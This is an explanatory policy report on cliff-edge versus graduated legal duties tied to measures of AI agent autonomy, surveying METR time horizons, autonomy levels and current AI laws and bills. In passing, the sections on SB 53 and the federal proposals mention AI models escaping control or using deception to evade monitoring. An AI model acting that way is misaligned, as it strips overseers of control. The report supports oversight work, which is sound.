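# Cliff-edge versus graduated obligations keyed to measured AI autonomy

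## What is a cliff-edge obligation, and which measures of AI autonomy could carry one?

A cliff-edge obligation is a legal duty, or a bundle of duties, that applies in full once a measured quantity reaches a threshold and does not apply at all below it. Tax codes contain many examples, and similar rules exist in employment law, car regulation and banking. Economists call this kind of threshold a "notch", meaning that a tiny increase in the measured quantity causes a large jump in the total burden.

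The problem now arises for AI agents, which are software systems that use an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions such as browsing the web or running code. Some agents ask a person before every step, while others work alone for hours. A legislature might reasonably want stricter duties for the agents that work alone. To write such a law, it has to choose a measure of autonomy, meaning how far an agent works without human involvement, and decide how the duties grow as the measure rises. The available measures differ a good deal in the kinds of duties they can support.

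### One agent under four schedules

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. In an example with illustrative figures, a developer improves an agent, raising its time horizon from 39 to 41 hours. Each extra hour is worth 2 million dollars a year to the developer, and the full set of legal duties, such as safety testing, incident reports and human supervision, costs 12 million dollars a year.

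The improvement earns the developer 4 million dollars a year. Its cost depends on the schedule, the rule that turns a score into a burden. The table compares four schedules, where h is the time horizon in hours and all costs are in millions of dollars a year.

| Schedule (illustrative) | Cost of duties, C(h) | At 39 hours | At 41 hours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0 if h is below 40; 12 from 40 up | 0 | 12 | 12 |
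| Tiers | 0 if h is below 20; 4 from 20; 8 from 40; 12 from 60 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Sliding scale | 0 up to 20; 0.3 × (h − 20) between 20 and 60; 12 from 60 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Risk weight | 6 × (h / 40), up to a maximum of 12 | 5.85 | 6.15 | 0.3 |

Under the single threshold, the developer pays 12 million dollars for an improvement worth 4 million. Tiers divide the measure into bands, each with its own fixed set of duties. The tiers in the table split the same 12 million into three jumps of 4 million, so the developer breaks even on the update. On a sliding scale, the burden rises continuously with the measure, and on this one the two extra hours cost 0.6 million.

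A risk weight is a number that multiplies a base obligation in proportion to estimated risk. Bank regulators use risk weights to set how much capital a bank must hold against a loan of a given size. In the example, the base obligation is 6 million dollars and the weight is h/40, which equals 1 at 40 hours. Regulators could also let the weight reflect factors besides the time horizon. If they halved the weight for an agent that can read files but not change them, its duties would cost about 2.9 million dollars at 39 hours and 3.1 million at 41.

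Expressing every duty as a cost hides the fact that some duties cannot increase gradually. A fee, an insurance minimum, the hours of outside testing and the share of an agent's actions that a person reviews can all grow by small amounts. Registration cannot, since a developer has either registered or not. A sliding scale therefore works only for duties that can vary in amount, and a law that also includes all-or-nothing duties will keep some cliff-edge.

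### Cliff-edges and kinks

The sliding scale in the example also has thresholds, at 20 and 60 hours, but the burden doesn't jump at either. Each hour between 20 and 60 adds 0.3 million dollars, and hours beyond 60 add nothing. These thresholds are kinks, where the burden C(h) is continuous and only its slope changes, whereas C(h) itself jumps at a cliff-edge.

Tax law has both cliff edges, called notches, and gradual phase-outs, sometimes for the same benefit. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) classifies the notches in tax systems and gives the US Saver's Credit, a subsidy for retirement saving, as an example. A married couple with an income of 30,000 dollars could claim 50 percent of up to 2,000 dollars in deposits. At 30,001 dollars the rate dropped to 20 percent, so one more dollar of income could cost the couple 600 dollars. In 2009, single first-time home buyers lost the whole of an 8,000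 dollar credit once their income passed 75,000 dollars. When Congress extended the credit in 2010, it made the phase-out gradual over a range of incomes, which replaced the notch with kinks.

A threshold can also combine a jump with a change of slope, which Slemrod calls a zigzag notch. Israel's municipal property tax had this shape. In one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, the yearly rate was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 shekels, on the entire floor area, for larger ones. The bill therefore jumped by about 1,682 shekels at 120 square metres, and each further square metre added 54.70 shekels instead of 40.68. An AI law would have the same shape if it exempted agents with time horizons below 40 hours and charged all others 0.3 million dollars for each hour of their time horizon, counting from zero. The cost would jump to 12 million dollars at 40 hours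 and rise by 0.3 million with each further hour.

Another of Slemrod's distinctions matters more for choosing a measure. He separates quantity notches, which depend on the size of something, such as income or floor space, from characteristic notches, which depend on what kind of thing is taxed, such as debt or equity, groceries or a restaurant meal. Many characteristics vary by degrees, so a legislature could in principle tax them by degrees. For others, such as whether a business is a partnership or a corporation, Slemrod found it difficult to think of a meaningful continuous treatment. Measures of AI autonomy include both sorts.

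### Autonomy and capability

The example used time horizon because hours fit easily into a formula. Whether time horizon measures autonomy is less clear and depends on what autonomy is.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. This is separate from capability, which is how well the agent performs on difficult tasks. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak agent can run unsupervised on simple, well-defined work. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends largely on the tools an agent can use. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but processes calculations in the background all day with no one watching has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

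Other researchers use similar definitions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. It treats autonomy as one of four properties of an agent, alongside its power to affect its surroundings, the complexity of its goals and the range of tasks it can take on. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) draws on regulatory texts, including the EU AI Act, and adopts the term "decision autonomy" for a system's ability to implement decisions without human oversight. All of these definitions depend on the human's role in the work.

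There is less agreement about which systems count as agents. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition. OpenAI emphasises that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasises that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. Researchers also apply the word to systems that merely call a tool. A legislature that attaches duties to "agents" must therefore decide which systems qualify before it considers how autonomous they are, and that first cutoff is itself a characteristic notch.

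A law should follow the degree of human involvement if the worry is that nobody will catch an agent's mistakes in time, but give more weight to capability if the worry is what the agent could do once someone switched off its supervision. Feng and colleagues give an example in which two agents have similar capabilities but different levels of human involvement. Some AI companies treat the ability to earn money autonomously as a warning sign in their safety policies. One agent earns money entirely by itself, and another fails the same test only because it stops to ask for approval. If a user can give that approval with a single click, the two pose similar risks, and a large jump in duties between them would be hard to justify.

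### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler et al., 2025). The paper expresses the difficulty of a task as the time people need for it, so that a score has a meaning outside the benchmark that produced it.

METR first times people on the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If two people need 4 and 9 hours, the geometric mean is 6 hours.) Like new hires, the professionals have no background knowledge of the project, so METR thinks they probably take longer than someone who already knows the work.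 Some tasks have no reliable timings, and for these METR uses expert estimates.

An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, with six independent runs at each, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. The results give a success rate for short tasks, longer tasks and so on. METR fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from near certainty on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds the detail that the curve uses the logarithm of human time. With t for the human time of a task, and a and b for two numbers fitted to each agent, the predicted chance of success is

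P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·ln t)))

This equals one half when a = b·ln t, so the 50 percent time horizon is t = e^(a/b). By the same algebra, the horizon at 80 percent success is the 50 percent horizon divided by 4^(1/b). For an agent with b = 1, a 40-hour horizon at 50 percent is a 10-hour horizon at 80 percent. A statute that mentioned "a time horizon of 40 hours" without a success rate would omit the most important number. METR does not report a horizon at 99 percent because that would require many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on a few faulty ones.

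The 50 percent horizon is read from a fitted curve, so it can differ from what the raw results suggest. An online critique, *How to game the METR plot*, cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The model succeeded on roughly 60 percent of tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its 50 percent horizon at 59 minutes because it had solved no tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. The horizon also doesn't imply that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

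METR says its time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent can act autonomously. Agents typically finish these tasks several times faster than people, and a thousand separate one-hour jobs still count as one-hour work, however long the agent runs. In the terms of the previous section, time horizon is therefore a measure of capability, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify it under goal complexity for the same reason. It is relevant to autonomy because the agent works through METR's tasks without human help, so the score indicates what an agent could do if its user left it alone, but not whether users do leave it alone.

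The values have risen quickly. Kwa and colleagues put o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, at around 110 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the best models could complete nearly all the tasks in the suite, leaving few long ones to tell them apart. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its page saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

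In November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The hypothetical 40-hour threshold is therefore close to what the best agents could do in late 2026.

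In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons of individual models changed more. Their confidence intervals widened by 14 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the same held for the agent in the example, its horizon would rise from 39 hours to between 50 and 57, and it would cross the threshold only because the method changed.

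The score also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems whose answers a computer can check, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In the November update, according to Newsroom America, METR staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted scores on a general benchmark index into METR-style horizons and compared them with those OpenAI and Google report from internal work. At 80 percent success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison means that a legislature would have to specify the tasks as well as the hours. It does not show that METR measures its own tasks wrongly, because the internal projects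 are messier than benchmark tasks.

### Levels defined by the human's role

Measures that follow the definition of autonomy more closely use ordered levels. Feng and colleagues define five, each named for the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same agent, the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and opens the sources while the agent suggests searches and summarises on demand. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares a plan and divides the tasks with the agent and can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for preferences and direction while it plans and does the work. At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle, needs a password, or needs approval for a consequential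 step. At level 5 the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts a set of tasks while a user, either a person or another AI system, stands by. In the first round the user gives no help, and an agent that reaches a chosen success rate, T, is at level 5. If it falls short, the user grants approvals in the next round, as at level 4, then offers feedback, as at level 3, and so on until the agent reaches T.

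The outcome depends on T, since an agent might reach 50 percent alone but need someone to answer its questions to reach 80 percent. The measure also doesn't distinguish inability from design, because an agent that halts for a signature fails the first round whether it is stuck or its developer built in the pause. That may be acceptable for a law about human involvement, but it is a serious gap for a law about what the agent could do without the pause.

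Kasirzadeh and Gabriel based their scale on the car industry's levels of automated driving. It describes how much of the work an agent does alone, and runs from A.0, where the system depends entirely on its principal (the person or organisation it acts for), to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. At A.2, the agent handles a range of tasks while its principal stays ready to take control. At A.3, it does the majority of tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions, and at A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances. An evaluator could try to measure "majority" by counting the share of tasks that an agent does unaided, but the count would depend on how the evaluator divided the work into tasks.

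The two scales can rate the same system differently. For example, an agent might prepare a complete case file for a government office and wait for an official's signature before writing to the record. This agent is at level 4 of 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, but arguably at A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, because a person still makes the critical decision. Both ratings are reasonable on their own terms, so a statute that refers to "high autonomy" would need to specify one of the scales.

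The user-role level is also easy to change, because it describes a design choice. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the five levels for public offices and lists ways to move an agent between them. The simplest is a checkpoint, a fixed pause at which a person must approve the work before it continues. Adding a checkpoint moves the agent towards level 4 at that step, and removing it moves the agent towards level 5, without changing how capable the underlying model is. Another method is to let the agent decide when to stop and ask, so it may act at level 5 on routine files and at a lower level on unusual ones. A law that assigned one level to each agent would have to specify whether the highest level or the usual one counts.

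### Inspecting the code

Cihon and colleagues tried a method that takes fewer resources because it doesn't require running the agent. Developers usually build agents on a software framework that connects a language model to tools, other agents and the user, and much of what determines autonomy appears in that code. The team worked with AutoGen, a widely used open-source framework, and rated five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern the agent's impact: the actions it can take, from conversation only to running arbitrary code, and the environment it works in, from restricted access to an open connection with the internet and the local machine. The other three concern oversight: how the agents' interactions are organised, whether a person is in the loop, and how much of the system's activity a person can see.

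Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight could run arbitrary code and seven never consulted the user, the highest rating on each of those attributes. The raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.64 overall, 0.67 for how interactions are organised, 0.65 for the human in the loop, 0.47 for visibility and 0.30 for actions. The low agreement on actions is a problem because a regulator would probably care most about what an agent can do. Someone reading the code may miss tools that developers wrote themselves or other frameworks they brought in.

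One parameter with three possible values sets whether a person is in the loop. Under "always" the agent seeks human input after every step, under "terminate" it continues until someone tells it to stop, and under "never" it does not wait for human input. Even under "always", an agent can continue after a delay with no human answer if its developer has also set an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues concede that code inspection misses behaviour that only appears in use. They also ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, which the three values cannot settle. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it leaves out how user and agent interact, which their own levels describe.

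### Which scales can carry which schedules

An ordered scale ranks agents without fixing the distance between them, so nobody can say whether the step from level 3 to level 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Suppose a legislature charged 3 million dollars a year for each level above the first, so that duties at the five levels cost 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 million (again illustrative figures). This is a set of tiers rather than a sliding scale, because no agent sits at level 3.4, and each of the four boundaries is a cliff-edge of 3 million dollars. The regular spacing comes from the numbering. If Feng and colleagues had labelled their levels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11, the same formula would produce a jump of 21 million dollars at the fourth level, with no change in any agent.

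Adding ordered ratings does not turn them into a quantity. If each of the five attributes that Cihon and colleagues rated were worth one to three points, two of their applications, AutoGen Studio and Langflow, would tie at 13 out of 15. AutoGen Studio keeps its agents' interactions finite but offers users only logs, while Langflow lets interactions run without limit but gives users better visibility. The tie assumes that these two differences are equally important, and inspecting the code cannot establish that.

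Risk weights have the same problem if regulators derive them from ranks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's power to affect its surroundings from E.0 to E.5, based on how much it can change and whether it acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly in the physical world. A regulator who multiplied a base duty by that number would impose twice as much on an E.4 agent as on an E.2 agent, though the numbers are only ranks. Regulators could instead assign each level a weight by judgment and multiply it by a quantity such as the number of tasks an agent performs in a year. The burden would then rise smoothly with use and jump at each boundary between levels.

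By contrast, a legislature can base a graduated obligation on a time horizon measured in hours, because 40 hours is twice 20 and a score of 39.5 hours is meaningful. It still has to decide whether the obligation should grow with each added hour or with each doubling. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks get hardly any more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling adds about the same difficulty.

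The speed of progress supports the same conclusion. The sliding scale in the example runs from 20 to 60 hours, and at one doubling every 3.6 months the best agents would cross it in under six months. A schedule that added 3 million dollars for each doubling above 5 hours would reach 12 million at 80 hours, and the agents would take a little over 14 months to cross it.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, each additional unit represents the same increase. If Lewis is right, a sliding scale in hours cannot guarantee that equal steps in burden match equal steps in capability, let alone in risk. It can still work as a rule. Governments tax income by the dollar without assuming that each dollar benefits its owner equally, but they do need a definition of income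 that people can apply.

A legislature can also set obligations that rise in steps even when the underlying measure is continuous. The US Gas Guzzler Tax on new cars depends on fuel economy, which varies continuously and is fairly easy to measure, but Slemrod notes that the tax rises in steps, with jumps of up to 1,300 dollars between adjacent bands.

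## Where do AI laws and bills set thresholds now, and how much changes at each one?

No AI law uses a time horizon or a user-role level as its trigger. The laws in force rely mainly on training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and on the developer's revenue. Both are easier to establish than autonomy, because a developer can estimate compute from its chips and the hours they ran, and its accountants already report revenue. But neither measures how far an agent works without a person. The same model can power both a closely supervised agent and an unsupervised one, and a compute threshold treats them alike.

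How much a developer gains by staying below a threshold depends on how much its duties increase there. Across current laws and bills, that increase ranges from a few extra documents to a ban on release without government approval.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 has two tiers for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the lower tier starts at roughly 10^23 operations used in training, for models that generate text, speech, images or video. Providers in that tier must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

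The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model belongs there once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattacks, and evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Obligations increase more for free and open-source models, because the Act exempts them from most of the lower tier's documentation requirements but withdraws that exemption at the upper tier. The maximum fine is the same in both tiers, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

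A provider above the 10^25 line may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may place a model below the line in the upper tier. To decide whether to move a model up, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the size of the training data, the compute, the number of users, and the model's reach among businesses, which the annex presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Another criterion, on benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do, includes the number of tasks it can perform without further training, the tools it has access to, and its "level of autonomy and scalability".

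This is the only place where the Act names autonomy as a reason to put a model in a stricter tier. It gives no unit, scale or level at which autonomy becomes decisive, so a provider cannot work out in advance whether a more autonomous model would be put in that tier. The Commission weighs autonomy together with the other criteria in the annex.

Autonomy also appears in the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who receives public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This wording makes the obligation graduated, since a system that acts more independently needs more oversight, but the Act doesn't specify how much oversight each level of autonomy requires. The duty also begins with a characteristic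 notch, because it applies only if a system's intended use makes it high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned the timing of the high-risk rules and did not change the 10^25 figure.

Under the 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, a company that uses 0.9 × 10^25 for further training has no provider duties, while one that uses 1.1 × 10^25 becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the tier's own threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. Few modifications are that large. A company can make a model much more autonomous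 with tools, a longer time limit and a little extra training, and remain far below a third.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold up to date as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can amend Annex XIII the same way, so it could in principle replace "level of autonomy" with a defined measure without a new law.

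Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. She objects that the AI Office, the Commission body in charge, has little power over the definitions it must enforce, because providers still partly decide what counts as "safe", as a conclusive evaluation or as enough testing. For example, the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, asks signatories to define measurable tiers of systemic risk for their own models, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Each company chooses the measure and the levels. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them.

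### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and combines two thresholds. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than 500 million dollars in revenue in the previous calendar year.

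A company that has crossed only the compute threshold has modest duties. With each new frontier model, it must publish a short report that covers topics such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who raise safety concerns.

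Above 500 million dollars in revenue, a frontier developer's duties grow considerably. The company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, report regularly to the state on the risks of using its models internally, and give employees an anonymous channel for concerns. Civil penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation apply only to these large frontier developers.

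Under the combined tests, a developer with a 2 × 10^26 model whose revenue rose from 490 million to 510 million dollars would take on all the duties of a large frontier developer the next year, though its model would be no more capable or autonomous than before. A competitor with 10 billion dollars in revenue and a 0.9 × 10^26 model would have none of these duties. The law's size test protects small companies from fixed costs, but it ignores some differences in risk.

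SB 53 addresses autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a model escaping its developer's or user's control, and a model carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight. Developers must therefore consider autonomy when they assess risk, but having a more autonomous model does not bring a company under the law.

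Only the legislature can change California's thresholds. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in implementing the law.

New York's RAISE Act, after amendments that brought it close to SB 53, applies from January 2027. It uses the same pair of thresholds as SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, and its fines rise to 3 million dollars for repeated violations. Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315, which Ziosi describes as a framework inspired by SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks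 and incident reporting, and defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise finds an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks. At each state threshold, developers mostly take on duties to write and publish documents and keep the promises in them, and no state regulator has to approve a model before its release.

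### The federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress, none of which had passed as of December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ a good deal in how much would change for a developer they cover.

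The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million. State laws apply a revenue test only to large developers. ArcaMax reported that the draft's duty to publish a safety framework began at $500 million. Together, these thresholds divide companies that train frontier models into three classes, with no duties below $50 million, some between $50 million and $500 million, and the full set above that.

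FPF also found that the state definitions of a critical safety incident include a model using deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, which the June draft left out. The state provision is one of the few in existing law triggered by what an AI system does rather than by its size, and it does not require a score.

The bill that followed on 23 July kept the division by size. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its tiered requirements include model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Policy Gradients, a newsletter, reported that the July bill would also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and would override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Representative Lori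 Trahan has since revised the bill without its original Republican co-author. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues regard this as a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. Obligations would rise sharply at the bill's definition of an advanced model. A developer whose model fell just short of the definition could release it at once, while one whose model just met it would have to wait for the regulator and might be refused. Like registration, approval is all-or-nothing, though a regulator could vary how much evidence it asks for.

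The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Targeted News Service dates the draft text to 2 December 2026, the day before Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. In the outline they released in November, the sponsors promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, with federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

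The draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, two powers that come close to regulating autonomy directly. CAISI could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to AI development, and it could require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

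Unlike the thresholds in the other instruments, a limit on growth applies to the rate of increase instead of the level. Suppose CAISI allowed time horizons to double no faster than once every six months (an illustrative figure). A developer whose best agent has a 20-hour horizon could reach 40 hours after six months and comply. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 63 hours and break the limit. No particular number of hours matters under such a rule, so a developer has no reason to stop just below one. The rule still has a threshold, though, and a company whose horizon doubles in 5.9 months would be in breach. Checking compliance also takes two measurements, each with its own error.

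The power over human oversight is closer to the levels defined by the user's role. CAISI might, for instance, require a person to approve every change an agent makes to a training run, which would cap autonomy for that kind of work. In the running example, by contrast, a developer may build a more autonomous agent if it accepts heavier duties. The draft leaves both kinds of limit to the agency, which could tighten or loosen them without returning to Congress.

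Hashim and colleagues see the draft's timetable as its main weakness. Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once, but most other measures would wait 18 months. At the recent pace, time horizons would double five times in that time, so a 40-hour horizon would grow to 1,280 hours. A threshold written into the statute today would be obsolete before it took effect, which is a strong reason to let an agency set the numbers.

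### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The draft classed models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked the figure in a 17 October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

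David Sacks raised the subject again on 30 November, pointing out that the leading models now take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. He argues that if testing, audits and paperwork cost about the same for every developer, they take a larger share of a small developer's budget, so rules for advanced AI end up favouring the companies that can most easily afford them.

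The arithmetic supports part of Sacks's objection, since a fixed compute threshold falls further behind the leading models each year and more developers cross it as compute gets cheaper. Whether this harms small companies depends on which duties apply at the threshold. In California, a developer with a frontier model and little revenue has only the lighter duties, and the June federal draft entirely exempted companies with revenue under $50 million. A similar revenue test would address much of the objection without changing the compute threshold.

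Anthropic's side of the dispute is harder to state, because its public reply dealt mostly with other complaints. In that reply, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, wrote that the draft's "threshold" came directly from California law (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He was probably referring to the level of harm that counts as catastrophic, since California's compute threshold is 10^26. He added that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds, to make the national standard as strong as possible.

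There is still a reasonable case for 10^25. The EU already uses it, so companies that offer large models in Europe have to track it. Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability, and better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less of it. A threshold of 10^27 would cover only the largest training runs, so a regulator would learn little about the models just behind them.

Safety advocates, by contrast, criticized the same draft for demanding too little of the companies it covered. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would need a federal court's permission to block a model. The department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim also cites the lawyer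 Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

These criticisms are in tension. If Bullock is right, the fixed costs Sacks cites would be small, even for a startup. If Congress strengthened the audits as Hashim wants, those costs would rise and the position of the threshold would matter more. The right place for a compute threshold depends on how much the obligations increase there, but the dispute over 10^25 mostly treated the two as separate questions.

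### Company frameworks

The thresholds closest to autonomy thresholds are in AI companies' own safety policies. Three leading developers have thresholds for AI systems that do AI research, because such systems could speed up the development of their successors.

Anthropic's 2025 policy set two thresholds. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to tighten its security and publish a case that it had reduced the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. A model would reach the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and Anthropic would then need even stronger security. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with a version that relies more on regular risk reports and less on fixed safeguards at each level.

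The threshold in the new version is AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

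A law could hardly work this way, because the threshold depends on the pace of progress across a company, which is not a property of any agent and which no test measures. Anthropic reached its conclusion by judgment, ahead of the evidence, and was free to do so because it had set the threshold itself. If that conclusion had triggered heavy legal duties, a company with the same evidence would have had a strong reason to wait for the next model's results.

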